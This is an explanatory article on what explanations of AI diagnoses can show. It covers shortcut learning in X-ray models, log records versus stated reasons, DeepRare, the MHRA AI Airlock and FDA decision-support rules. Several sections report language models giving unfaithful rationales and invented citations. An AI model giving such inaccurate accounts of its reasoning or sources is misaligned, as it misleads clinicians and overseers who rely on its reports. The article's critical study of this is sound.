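# What an Explanation of an AI Diagnosis Can and Cannot Show Clinicians and Regulators

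## What it means to explain an AI diagnosis

Diagnostic AI is software that takes patient information, such as a scan, blood results or the text of a medical record, and returns a suggested diagnosis or the probability of one. Many systems also return a coloured map laid over the image, a ranking of findings, a log of steps or a paragraph of reasons. People call all of these explanations, but they are produced in different ways and can be used to answer different questions. How a system produces its answer determines what each explanation can show.

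### How the systems reach an answer

An image classifier turns a picture into a probability. The classic design, the convolutional neural network, passes small numerical filters over the image, then more filters over the results, layer after layer, until it has a short list of numbers from which it computes a probability for each disease. The software learns these filters during training by comparing its outputs with the known labels of thousands of images and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used a network with 6,963,081 parameters to read chest X-rays shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. Under medical guidelines, the makers of a statistical model should report every variable and its coefficient. Zech and colleagues called that level of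 transparency fundamentally incompatible with deep learning. With millions of parameters, no one can look up which of them represents a cloudy patch in the left lung.

A risk score works from a short list of facts, such as age, blood pressure and a few lab values. In its simplest form it multiplies each fact x by a fixed weight w, adds the products to a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

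p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

A person can read the reasons for this model's score from its numbers. For example, a doctor can use the weight on age to work out how much the total would drop for a patient ten years younger. *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI* (Menon, Omar and colleagues, 2024) counts small linear models like this one, along with shallow decision trees (short chains of if-then questions), among the models that people can interpret directly. But developers can also build a risk score out of a large neural network, and then only the list of inputs is easy to read.

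A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Given a case history, it computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one to the text, and repeats. Any diagnosis it gives is a series of tokens produced this way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes, and describes the strategies encoded in them as inscrutable to the model's developers. These strategies are hard to decipher partly because a single neuron typically has several unrelated functions.

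Researchers can sometimes get further by examining a model's internal components. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. They gave the model the case of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, pain under the right ribs and mildly raised liver enzymes. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy, yet internal components associated with it became active. When the researchers suppressed those components, the model stopped suggesting a question about visual disturbances and suggested one about appetite, which fits a bile-duct or gallbladder problem instead. This is good evidence that preeclampsia was an actual intermediate step. However, this was a textbook case, and the method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about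 a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Multi-step systems, usually called agents, use a program that lets a language model take several actions before it answers. The model might search the patient's record, call an image classifier, look up a guideline and revise its first guess. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) distinguishes agents from older models by their use of outside tools, stored internal state and coordination of many actions. An agent leaves a much longer record of its steps than a classifier does, though the language model that picks each step is as opaque as before. This record matters because an agent can make bad decisions on the way to a correct diagnosis. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) replays hospital cases from admission onwards, releases only the evidence available at each point, and has a separate language model rate every interim decision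 for validity and potential harm. It counts the cases in which a system reached an acceptable final diagnosis after making a potentially unsafe decision.

### Why this and not that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys work in psychology and philosophy, most of which treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. People who ask why something happened are usually asking, implicitly, why it happened rather than something else. Miller calls this alternative the foil, and illustrates it with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. The program labels one picture a spider rather than a beetle because the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If the foil is an octopus, leg count no longer explains the label, and the answer is that the program only classifies arthropods.

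Similarly, a hazy patch in the lung on a chest X-ray may explain why a system classified the image as pneumonia rather than normal, but it does much less to explain why the system didn't classify it as heart failure, which can also make the lungs look hazy.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the objection that contrastive theories of explanation are interesting but unnecessary, because older theories can already handle comparisons. It still recommends contrastive explanations because comparing one case with one alternative is easier than describing a whole model. This approach suits diagnosis, since doctors already work from a list of possible diseases.

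*Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish, Brigden and Hall, 2020) adopts the philosopher James Woodward's requirement that an explanation should answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions. An explanation of why the system answered "pneumonia" should enable the listener to say roughly what the system would have answered if the patch had been absent, or if the patient had been forty years younger.

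Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as a patient's score, while a global explanation describes which features the model relies on across patients. Neither can replace the other. A model that responds to lung tissue in most films may have responded to something else in a particular film, and a reader can infer little about the next thousand patients from a few reassuring local explanations.

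Explanations also differ in where they come from. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how its inputs produce its output, as with the small risk score above. A post hoc explanation, such as most heat maps, comes from a separate method that someone applies after the model has given its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has checked it. Their example is attention, a component of language models. Many researchers read its weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that interpretation.

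Doctors give post hoc explanations too, though a colleague can at least ask them follow-up questions. Menon and colleagues point out that a physician who relied partly on intuition may afterwards offer a narrative that fits the decision to a valid line of reasoning.

### A true record and a real reason

Suppose a hospital's system flags a chest X-ray for pneumonia and attaches a log in which every line is true. The film arrived at 03:12 from a portable scanner on an inpatient ward. The software shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels and passed it to version 2.1 of the model, which returned a score of 0.91. This was above the threshold of 0.50, so the system raised a flag.

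This is procedural transparency, a true record of what the system did, including the data it read, the versions and sources it used and the order of its steps. The record is useful for discovering, for example, that the system read the wrong patient's film or ran an outdated model. But it doesn't show why the number was 0.91 and not 0.20. The haze in the right lung may have raised the number, and so may the use of a portable scanner, since hospitals tend to use portable scanners on patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. A substantive explanation would settle this, because it is an account of what made the model give this diagnosis and not another, good enough to predict how the answer would change with the case.

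The scanner is a realistic worry. Zech and colleagues used X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were positive for pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random X-ray with the disease above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing). Ranking X-rays only by the hospital they came from gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

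The researchers then drew training sets in which only the pneumonia rates differed. When the rates were equal at both training hospitals, the network did about as well on films from Indiana (0.732) as on films from those two hospitals (0.739). When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on films from the training hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. That pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using signs of where a film came from. Such signs were plentiful. Other networks in the study identified NIH and Mount Sinai films with over 99.9% accuracy, and separated Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency ones without error. A log of any of these runs could have been completely accurate without showing what the network relied on.

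Suppose the diagnosis comes with a heat map that highlights the patient's right lung. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration call a pneumonia heat map plausible if it highlights the areas where a radiologist would expect to see signs of the disease. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility more broadly, as how convincing an explanation is to people, and distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. The heat map of the lung is plausible, but nobody can tell by looking at it whether it is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The faithful map might even be one that highlights the metal marker technicians place in the corner of the film, and a clinician could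 easily mistake that for a glitch.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without reflecting how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the tool, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. To test whether an explanation is faithful to how the model works, researchers have to intervene on the system. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes the usual approach with language models, which is to alter the input and check whether the stated reasoning tracks the change in the output. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), only 19.2% of the symptoms that clinical language models cited had driven the answer.

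Faithfulness comes in degrees, however. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out some of what the model did, so Jacovi and Goldberg ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. This question matters most when log lines and stated reasons appear on the same page, because readers may trust the reasons as much as the log when only trust in the log is justified. This can happen in a structured account, which is a document or screen that sets out in a fixed order how a system arrived at a diagnosis.

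### Shortcuts and automation bias

A model that bases its diagnosis on the hospital rather than the lungs is using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. The best-known example in chest imaging is the drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Drains are common in films labelled "collapsed lung" because doctors insert them after making the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that scored an AUC of 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on films without. Zech and colleagues warn that, in an emergency department, such a model could miss patients who have not yet been treated.

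Shortcuts also appear in newer models. Pedersen and colleagues found signs of them in MedCLIP, a model trained on both X-rays and medical text, although the gap between films with and without drains was small (0.840 against 0.812) and some of their drain labels were wrong. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that one such model relied on pacemaker wires and ECG leads to tell normal chest films from abnormal ones. In *RoentMod* (2025), researchers digitally added a single disease to normal X-rays, and the scores for other diseases changed in every model they tested. Some of these changes may be reasonable because certain conditions occur together, but adding fluid in the lungs should not change the score for a hernia. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models relying on shortcuts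 lost half their predictive performance on films from new hospitals.

A clinician who reviews each flag is supposed to catch such errors. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, weakens that safeguard. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers of medical images did worse when researchers showed them deliberately incorrect computer marks. Over-reliance could explain that result, but so could distraction. An explanation could help by exposing a bad reason for the flag, or do harm by making a wrong answer more convincing.

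### Who is asking

Writing for the PHG Foundation, a health-policy group in Cambridge, Ordish and colleagues list the audiences for explanations of medical AI and doubt that any one explanation will satisfy them all.

A clinician has to decide whether to treat the patient, and for what. The explanation useful for that decision is mainly local and contrastive. It identifies what in the film raised the score and why the model's output was pneumonia rather than heart failure, which needs different drugs. Some global knowledge also helps. A doctor who knows that the model tends to score portable films high can give less weight to a score of 0.91 on one.

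A regulator deciding whether to let a device onto the market cares less about one film than about whether the device is safe and effective across the patients and hospitals where people will use it, and whether its performance rests on shortcuts. Ordish and colleagues suggest that readable models, or methods that turn a model into decision rules, would make it easier to check the features a model relies on against the scientific literature.

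Incident investigators do not appear on Ordish and colleagues' list, but they have the most use for a log. If the flag was wrong and the patient was harmed, they need to know which film the system read, which version ran, what it displayed and where the error occurred. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) found that scores ranking the importance of inputs were stable for single predictions but could not reliably diagnose failures in the runs of multi-step agents. Records of the runs could, and they showed that agents lost track of their own state 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. An investigator who has found the faulty step will still want to know whether the model would make the same mistake on the next patient, which the log does not show.

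Patients want to know what the result means for them, how far to trust it and what they can do about it. Menon and colleagues take as a guide informed consent, in which physicians are expected to describe risks, benefits and alternatives in plain language and invite questions, but not to recite everything they know. For the X-ray patient, that might mean learning that software flagged the film, that a doctor has looked at it and agrees or disagrees, and which further test would confirm or rule out the finding.

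## What a structured account of a diagnosis contains

In a structured account, lines from the software's log, references to documents, and sentences written by a language model can look alike. In 2025 British regulators examined explanations of this kind for a system that helps plan cancer treatment.

### OncoFlow and the AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. Its AI Airlock is a sandbox in which companies test new AI devices with the regulator. On 18 March 2025 the Airlock team held an online workshop on explanations with people from the health service, government, universities and industry. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* summarises the discussion.

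The case study was OncoFlow, which prepares cases for the meetings where cancer specialists agree on treatment. Doctors have already diagnosed the cancer before OncoFlow is used, so it is not a diagnostic system. But an account of a diagnosis can have all the same parts.

OncoFlow uses two models. Model 1 reads free-text pathology and radiology reports and extracts facts such as the tumour's size and whether the cancer has spread. Model 2 takes those facts, retrieves matching passages from treatment guidelines and proposes options. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (October 2025) describes tests on breast cancer reports from Barts Health, a group of London hospitals. Model 1 was up to 90% accurate at extracting clinical information, and Model 2 was 92% accurate at retrieving the relevant guidelines. If Model 1 extracts a fact incorrectly, Model 2 can retrieve a guideline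 that matches the extracted facts but not the patient.

The workshop discussed three ways to explain such a system. The most general is an explainability statement, a written description of what the system does, what data it uses and how it arrives at its suggestions. Participants cited one from Healthily (2021), the maker of a symptom-checking app, which announced it as the first that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, had reviewed. Such a statement is the same for every patient. The ICO's *Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis* would class it as mostly a process-based explanation, which covers how an organisation set up and tested its system, rather than an outcome-based one, which covers the result for one patient. Participants found that current statements often lack detail on how users will interpret them,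 and suggested that the MHRA endorse a template.

The "model reasoning" display is a patient-specific flowchart that runs from the input, such as a test result, to the recommendation, so that a clinician can spot a doubtful step. The MHRA describes it as showing how the AI thinks, which overstates what it shows. OncoFlow's team added a feature that made the model explain its own steps, but such an explanation may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer. Participants thought the display was a useful starting point but wanted it to flag missing data sources. They also worried that a system working only from the health record would miss a patient's preferences and social circumstances, which doctors usually learn about by talking to the patient.

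Feature scores rank inputs by their influence on an output. OncoFlow's team used SHAP and LIME, which estimate that influence by varying the inputs and observing how the output changes. A SHAP chart in the workshop report ranks words in clinical reports by their effect on the facts the AI extracted. Such a chart might help show why Model 1 recorded a cancer as having spread, but not why Model 2 preferred one drug to another. Participants objected that SHAP and LIME rely on models that themselves need explaining, and that the top-scoring factors may not match clinical reasoning. They suggested comparing the methods with one another and with what clinicians find plausible, though the second comparison would test only plausibility.

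Some doubts applied to explanation in general. Participants warned that too much detail can lower confidence and too little can lead to blind trust. Some were also wary of using one AI system to check another, since both could be wrong.

Of 16 clinicians surveyed for the OncoFlow project, only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without reasons. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic behind a recommendation, six wanted step-by-step reasoning and three were satisfied with a brief summary. The survey measured preferences and did not test whether any of these formats helps clinicians notice a mistake.

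The workshop report states on its first page that it is not MHRA policy. The organisers took notes but did not record the workshop or use a structured method of analysis, and MHRA advises readers to treat the findings as exploratory. The agency's web page on the programme, *AI Airlock*, says that the reports from both phases, the second of which ended in May 2026, are not formal guidance.

### One patient, eight lines

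Suppose the hospital that flagged the 03:12 chest film has a multi-step system. A language model reads the patient's record, calls the image classifier, searches the hospital's guidelines and suggests a diagnosis of pneumonia. This is an invented account of the case:

| Line | Text | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 03:12:40. Received chest film and 14 record entries; stored copies. | Recorded step |
| 2 | 03:12:52. Image model 2.1 returned a pneumonia score of 0.91 (threshold 0.50). | Recorded step |
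| 3 | 03:13:05. Extraction model 1.4 returned: temperature 38.4 °C; cough for three days; BNP not reported. | Recorded step |
| 4 | 03:13:09. Searched guideline library, edition of 1 March 2026; retrieved two passages. | Recorded step |
| 5 | The patient has had a cough for three days (nursing note, 21:40). | Cited source |
| 6 | New shadowing on a chest film, with fever and cough, supports pneumonia (hospital guideline, section 2.1). | Cited source |
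| 7 | Heart failure is less likely because the haze is on one side only. | Stated reason |
| 8 | Pneumonia ranks first mainly because of the haze in the right lung. | Stated reason |

A recorded step proves that the software performed an operation and got a certain result. An auditor can check this against the log, but the result may still be wrong. BNP, in line 3, is a blood marker that rises in heart failure. If the patient's BNP was very high but the result was in a scanned letter that the extraction model failed to read, line 3 would still be accurate, because the model did return "not reported". Only someone who opened the letter would discover the mistake, and line 3 gives no reason to open it.

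OncoFlow also writes "Not Reported" when key information such as the tumour grade is missing. This is safer than guessing, but a reader can't tell whether the hospital never measured the value or the model overlooked it. Extraction errors also add up. If a model extracted each fact correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, an eight-fact summary would be entirely correct only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

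A line in the account can also look like a recorded step without being one. For example, "Compared with the previous film" would be a recorded step if the software wrote it on opening the earlier film. If the language model wrote it, the line would only be a claim, and an auditor should check whether the log shows any access to that film.

Cited sources are easier for a clinician to check because they can be opened with a click. For example, the clinician can see whether the nursing note in line 5 mentions a three-day cough. But a citation can fail in several ways, and a quick check will catch only some of them.

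The document might not exist, or it might concern something else. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) gave language models 36 scenarios about nerve and muscle diseases that doctors easily confuse, and told some of the models to cite an article from PubMed, the main index of medical research, for every claim. Of the 577 distinct article numbers that Claude Opus 4.6 produced, 5.9% did not exist, 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and 15.3% belonged to relevant papers. A doctor who checked only that the numbers were real would have missed most of the bad citations. These models cited from memory, so a system that searches a library, as in line 4, should do better.

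Even a source on the right subject may not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on open biomedical questions and had two language models check the agents' citations against the titles and abstracts of the cited papers. One model judged that 15.9% of the real citations did not support the claim, and the other judged that 10.6% did not. Some of those papers may support the claim in their full text. *OpenBioRQ* also found no detectable link between wrong citations and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded, so a poorly grounded answer won't necessarily have wrong citations.

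Quoting the source word for word helps, but a genuine quotation may not fully support the claim it accompanies. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 questions and the relevant sections of four heart and diabetes guidelines, and asked for an exact quotation after every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but another language model, acting as judge, rated only 37.1% of the claims as fully supported by the quotations. GPT-5 mini, the best model in the study, reached 78.3%.

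Most of the shortfall came from quoting too little. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%. In line 6, for example, the guideline might mention shadowing and fever but not cough. The line would then be only partly supported, but a hurried reader who recognised the quotation as genuine would probably accept all of it.

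A high figure for citation quality can include claims that the cited source does not directly support. Ahmed and colleagues built a system that answers from a database of verified papers, and report 99% agreement between claims and sources in a check of 200 claims. They counted a claim as agreeing if the cited abstract did not contradict it. The abstract directly supported 53% of the claims, and most of the rest were on the right topic but went beyond what the abstract stated.

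A stated reason proves only that the model produced that sentence. Line 7 makes some medical claims that a doctor can assess. The doctor can check whether the haze is on one side, and one-sided haze does count somewhat against heart failure. The doctor can also act on the line by ordering a BNP test, which in this case would reveal the overlooked result. But reading the line cannot establish whether the one-sided haze affected the system's answer.

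Line 8 has a more basic problem because the language model that wrote it received the image classifier's score, 0.91, but no information about how the classifier computed it. If the score was high because the film came from a portable scanner, the language model's input would not have shown that. The sentence about the right lung is as specific as anything in the log, but it is a guess based on what usually makes films look like pneumonia.

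### What makes a record dependable

Software should log each event automatically, as it happens. A summary that the language model writes afterwards can leave out a failed search or describe a search that never ran. In the Airlock pilot, OncoFlow logged its recommendations, its users' interactions and its source documents, each with a unique identifier, so that an auditor could trace a recommendation to the documents behind it.

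The log entry for an order should also come from the system that receives the order. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which AI agents order tests and drugs through a simulated hospital record. When an agent sends an order, the benchmark checks that the message is in a readable format, replies that the order succeeded and writes nothing to the record. When the researchers sent agents' orders to the actual record server, it rejected those addressed to a particular destination. If a hospital's system worked like the benchmark, its log could list a blood test that no laboratory had been asked to run.

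The log should identify the version of everything that could change the answer, including the models, their instructions and the guidelines. The review *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* recommends linking patients' findings to versioned diagnostic criteria and keeping the outputs under version control. Without a recorded version, an investigator who opens the guideline in line 6 a year later may find that section 2.1 has changed and be unable to tell whether the system misquoted it.

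The hospital also needs to store the inputs exactly as the model received them. In the experiments by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the software cut off each reply from the record server after 6,000 characters. A log entry that the agent had retrieved a patient's record would be true even if the software had cut the result that mattered before the model received it.

An investigator can use the saved versions and inputs to run the case again, which is a good way to find out whether a fault is still there. But language models don't always give the same answer twice, because they usually choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick a less likely token.

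Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 tasks five times each with identical inputs. At a temperature of 0.7, the model Llama 3.1 8B placed at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 28 tasks, the differences included the medical code, the recorded value or the dose. In 26 tasks, the model placed an order in some runs and none in others. At a temperature of 0.05, orders differed in 11 of the 21 tasks where the model placed any, but the differences never involved the code, value or dose. Both models in the study were small, so the rates are weak evidence about leading models. But they show that even a complete log of one run can be a poor guide to what the system will do next time.

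Suppose a system answers "pneumonia" in 80% of runs on a certain case and "heart failure" in 20%. Two runs will disagree 32% of the time (1 − 0.8² − 0.2²), so an investigator who reruns the case once and gets "heart failure" has not shown that the log was wrong. Rerunning it twenty or thirty times would give a fair idea of the split. That would also be useful to know because the doctor saw only one confident answer.

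Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always choose the most likely token. This made runs exactly repeatable on the computers that Bellibatlu and colleagues used. Runs can still differ at zero temperature, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding can change with the number of requests the hardware processes together. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these effects on several kinds of chip and found them negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. Reruns are therefore likely to be least reliable when the model gave two diagnoses similar probabilities, which is often when an investigator most wants to repeat the case.

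AutoMedica, another company in the Airlock pilot, asked its guideline assistant 1,000 questions, ten times each. MHRA reports that the answers varied mostly in wording and scored 94% and 97% on two measures of similarity in meaning. The results are encouraging, but an average could hide a few dangerous differences. Two otherwise identical answers may score as very similar even if one gives ten times the dose of the other.

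A model can also be consistently wrong. *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (2026) ran four models ten times on pediatric endocrinology cases. One of them, Diabetica-7B, gave incorrect answers with strong consistency at a temperature of 0.3.

### DeepRare and its expert reviewers

DeepRare is a system for diagnosing rare diseases, and its developers describe its reasoning as traceable. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested it on thousands of cases in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*. Given patients' symptoms and signs, it ranked the correct disease first 57.18% of the time on average, compared with 33.39% for the next best method.

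The system first translates the patient's description into standard terms. It searches the web, medical databases and a library of past cases for those terms, and runs other diagnostic programs. A language model then drafts a list of diseases, looks up each one and reconsiders the list. If it rules out every disease, the process starts again with a wider search. Once at least one disease remains, the model writes a rationale with links to sources, and a separate check removes links that don't work.

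The model writes the rationale after the list of diseases is final. In the paper's notation, the list D is an input to the step that produces the rationale R. The rationale could still be faithful, since the model had the same evidence when it made the list. But the design doesn't require the model to cite the evidence that led it to that list, and it could instead cite whatever best supports a conclusion it reached for other reasons.

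Zhao and colleagues had ten senior doctors who specialise in rare diseases review the references in a sample of 180 cases, with three doctors per case. The doctors saw the patient's information, the system's diagnosis and the references, and judged whether each reference was reliable and directly relevant to that diagnosis. On average, 95.4% of the references passed. Some of those that failed had web addresses that the system had invented, which suggests that the link check doesn't catch everything. Others were about the wrong disease, which happened when the diagnosis itself was wrong.

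This is a good result for the references. However, the abstract of the *Nature* version, *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), presents the same 95.4% as experts' agreement with the system's "reasoning chains" and as confirmation that those chains are valid. The doctors rated only the references, not the steps between the evidence and the diagnosis, and they could not tell whether a reference had influenced the list.

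In a separate analysis, three specialists reviewed DeepRare's reasoning in 200 cases where its top five diagnoses did not include the correct disease. They attributed 82 of these failures to giving findings the wrong weight. In some, the system gave too much weight to a positive antinuclear antibody test, which is common to many conditions, and too little to a very low level of alkaline phosphatase, which points to far fewer. The specialists attributed only five failures to how the system linked evidence to its claims. In the other 195 cases, a doctor who checked the references might well have found them in order and still have received the wrong diagnosis.

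Zhao and colleagues come closest to testing what drives the output when they compare the full system with the language model alone. GPT-4o ranked the correct disease first in 26.11% of cases by itself and in 54.67% as part of DeepRare. The searches and tools therefore greatly improve the rankings overall, but the comparison doesn't show which source mattered for a particular patient. Finding that out would require deleting a cited case report from the system's memory, rerunning the case several times and checking whether the disease moved down the list.

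## What regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain ask for

DeepRare's developers chose what to show a doctor alongside a diagnosis, but companies that sell diagnostic software also have to satisfy regulators. Regulators might ask for a record of the system's steps, evidence that it performs well, or a substantive explanation of each diagnosis. In the United States, the European Union and Britain, they ask mostly for evidence of performance. The few provisions that come close to requiring a substantive explanation apply mainly to software that doesn't analyse images, to emergency triage, and to decisions that no doctor has reviewed.

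### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which legally include software that diagnoses disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations, from the definition of a device. Companies can sell the excluded software without FDA review. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The guidance is not binding, so a company can take a different approach that satisfies the statute.

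To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a raw signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or makes recommendations to them, without replacing or directing their judgement.
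4. It enables them to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first two criteria depend on how raw the input is. A potassium level in a patient's record is medical information, but software that calculates the level from the chemical reaction in the test is a device. A single laboratory glucose result and a radiologist's report on a chest film are also information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern and the film itself is an image. FDA accepts that single measurements and continuous monitoring lie on a continuum, and gives examples to show where it would draw the line.

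A ranked list of possible diagnoses meets the third criterion. Software that names only one diagnosis would not, but FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate. Its examples include a program that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and gives a single answer when the alternatives are highly improbable.

FDA's pages are not entirely consistent here. *Step 6*, part of an online FDA tool for developers, puts any risk score for a specific disease outside the exemption. Under the guidance, the agency would tolerate a score that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and BNP, a blood marker for heart failure, but not one that predicts them within the next 24 hours. The guidance states the agency's position more fully.

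Only the fourth criterion concerns explanations, and FDA links it to automation bias. The agency worries that clinicians will follow incorrect advice, or will fail to act because the software did not prompt them. It assumes that clinicians who can examine the basis for a recommendation will use their own judgement. The guidance offers no evidence for this assumption about how people behave under pressure.

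### What the clinician has to be able to review

FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give clinicians the following information:

| Information | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | General documentation |
| Required inputs, how to obtain them and the quality they need | General documentation |
| The method in plain language, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or AI | General documentation |
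| The data behind the method, and whether they represent the clinician's patients | Background to the evidence of performance |
| Results of clinical validation studies | Evidence of performance |
| Relevant facts about this patient, and any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs | Partial record of steps |
| How the software applied its logic to this patient | Closest to a substantive explanation |

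The first five rows are the same for every patient, like the explainability statements that participants discussed at the AI Airlock workshop. A doctor could learn from these rows, for example, that the developers had tested the software only on adults.

The row on missing inputs would cover the entry "BNP not reported" in the invented account of a pneumonia diagnosis. One of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests treatments for kidney failure, also shows whether any expected information was missing from the patient's record. But as with OncoFlow's "Not Reported", the doctor would not learn why it was missing.

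The last row comes from the discussion after FDA's main list of recommendations, not from the list itself. There, the agency says that clearly understanding how the logic was applied will help clinicians understand the basis for a recommendation.

One of FDA's examples suggests that this matters in practice. It describes a hypothetical program that reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the labelling describes its purpose, users, patients and outputs. FDA would still treat the program as a device, because doctors cannot tell which information it considered, whether the validation data were independent and representative, or which key variables influenced the recommendations. FDA weighs these three failings together, so the example does not show that the third alone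 would make the program a device.

The kidney program passes because it takes its treatment options from practice guidelines and describes how the patient's information matches the criteria for each one. If the program consists of coded rules, this description can be an exact account of how it produced its list of options. A doctor can check whether a rule such as "offer this drug if the test result is below 30" applied to the patient, and can work out what would have happened with a result of 35.

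A language model can write the same description after arriving at its list in some other way. In its guidance, FDA does not ask for evidence that the description is faithful. It says some developers may need to do usability testing, but this would show whether clinicians understood the explanation, not whether it was true. A developer could therefore follow the recommendations as written with stated reasons like those in lines 7 and 8 of the pneumonia account. FDA might object if it discovered that the reasons had nothing to do with the output, but exempt software does not go through a review that would reveal this.

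The FDA's guidance mentions AI only in passing, as one possible method. The law firm Covington's analysis, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address.

A good explanation does not exempt software from regulation as a device if the decision is critical and time-sensitive, because FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis is therefore a device, even if it works entirely from the patient's record. Earlier guidance placed this limit under the third criterion. The law firm Covington notes that moving it to the fourth leaves FDA's overall approach unchanged, and that FDA has still not said when a decision becomes time-critical.

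Software for pneumonia may or may not qualify, depending on how urgent the situation is. One of FDA's examples of software that can qualify uses clinical guidelines to offer tests and treatments for adults with pneumonia symptoms. An alert that a patient's oxygen level is falling would probably be too urgent to qualify.

### Image software and device review

The hospital system that flagged the 03:12 chest film cannot use the exemption because it analyses an image. The statute excludes products with this kind of input however well their output can be explained, so the system would not qualify even if its image model were a short formula that any doctor could follow. FDA's list of products that remain devices includes software that highlights abnormalities in an image and software that ranks possible diagnoses according to an abnormality's size, shape or appearance.

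A company might be able to split such a system into an image classifier and a language model. The classifier would go through device review. The guidance counts a summary of the output of legally marketed image software as medical information, so a language model that received only the approved classifier's pneumonia score and the patient's record could, in principle, qualify for the exemption. FDA has a separate policy for products that combine exempt and regulated functions. The clinician would then be entitled to review the basis for the language model's recommendation, but not the basis for the classifier's score.

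FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most image-analysis software is in class II, and most of it reaches the market after the company shows that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. FDA can also set special controls, which are requirements for a particular type of device.

Section 892.2060 of the FDA's regulations covers software that helps radiologists assess lesions suspicious for cancer. The manufacturer has to describe the algorithm in detail, including its inputs, outputs, major components and limitations. It also has to describe its test protocols and datasets, and provide results showing that radiologists perform better with the software. The regulation does not require the software to explain its output for each patient.

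The FDA still uses this approach. On 30 November 2026 it published a final order on software that analyses images from swallowed capsule cameras. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), the special controls address risks such as algorithm failure, false positives and electromagnetic compatibility.

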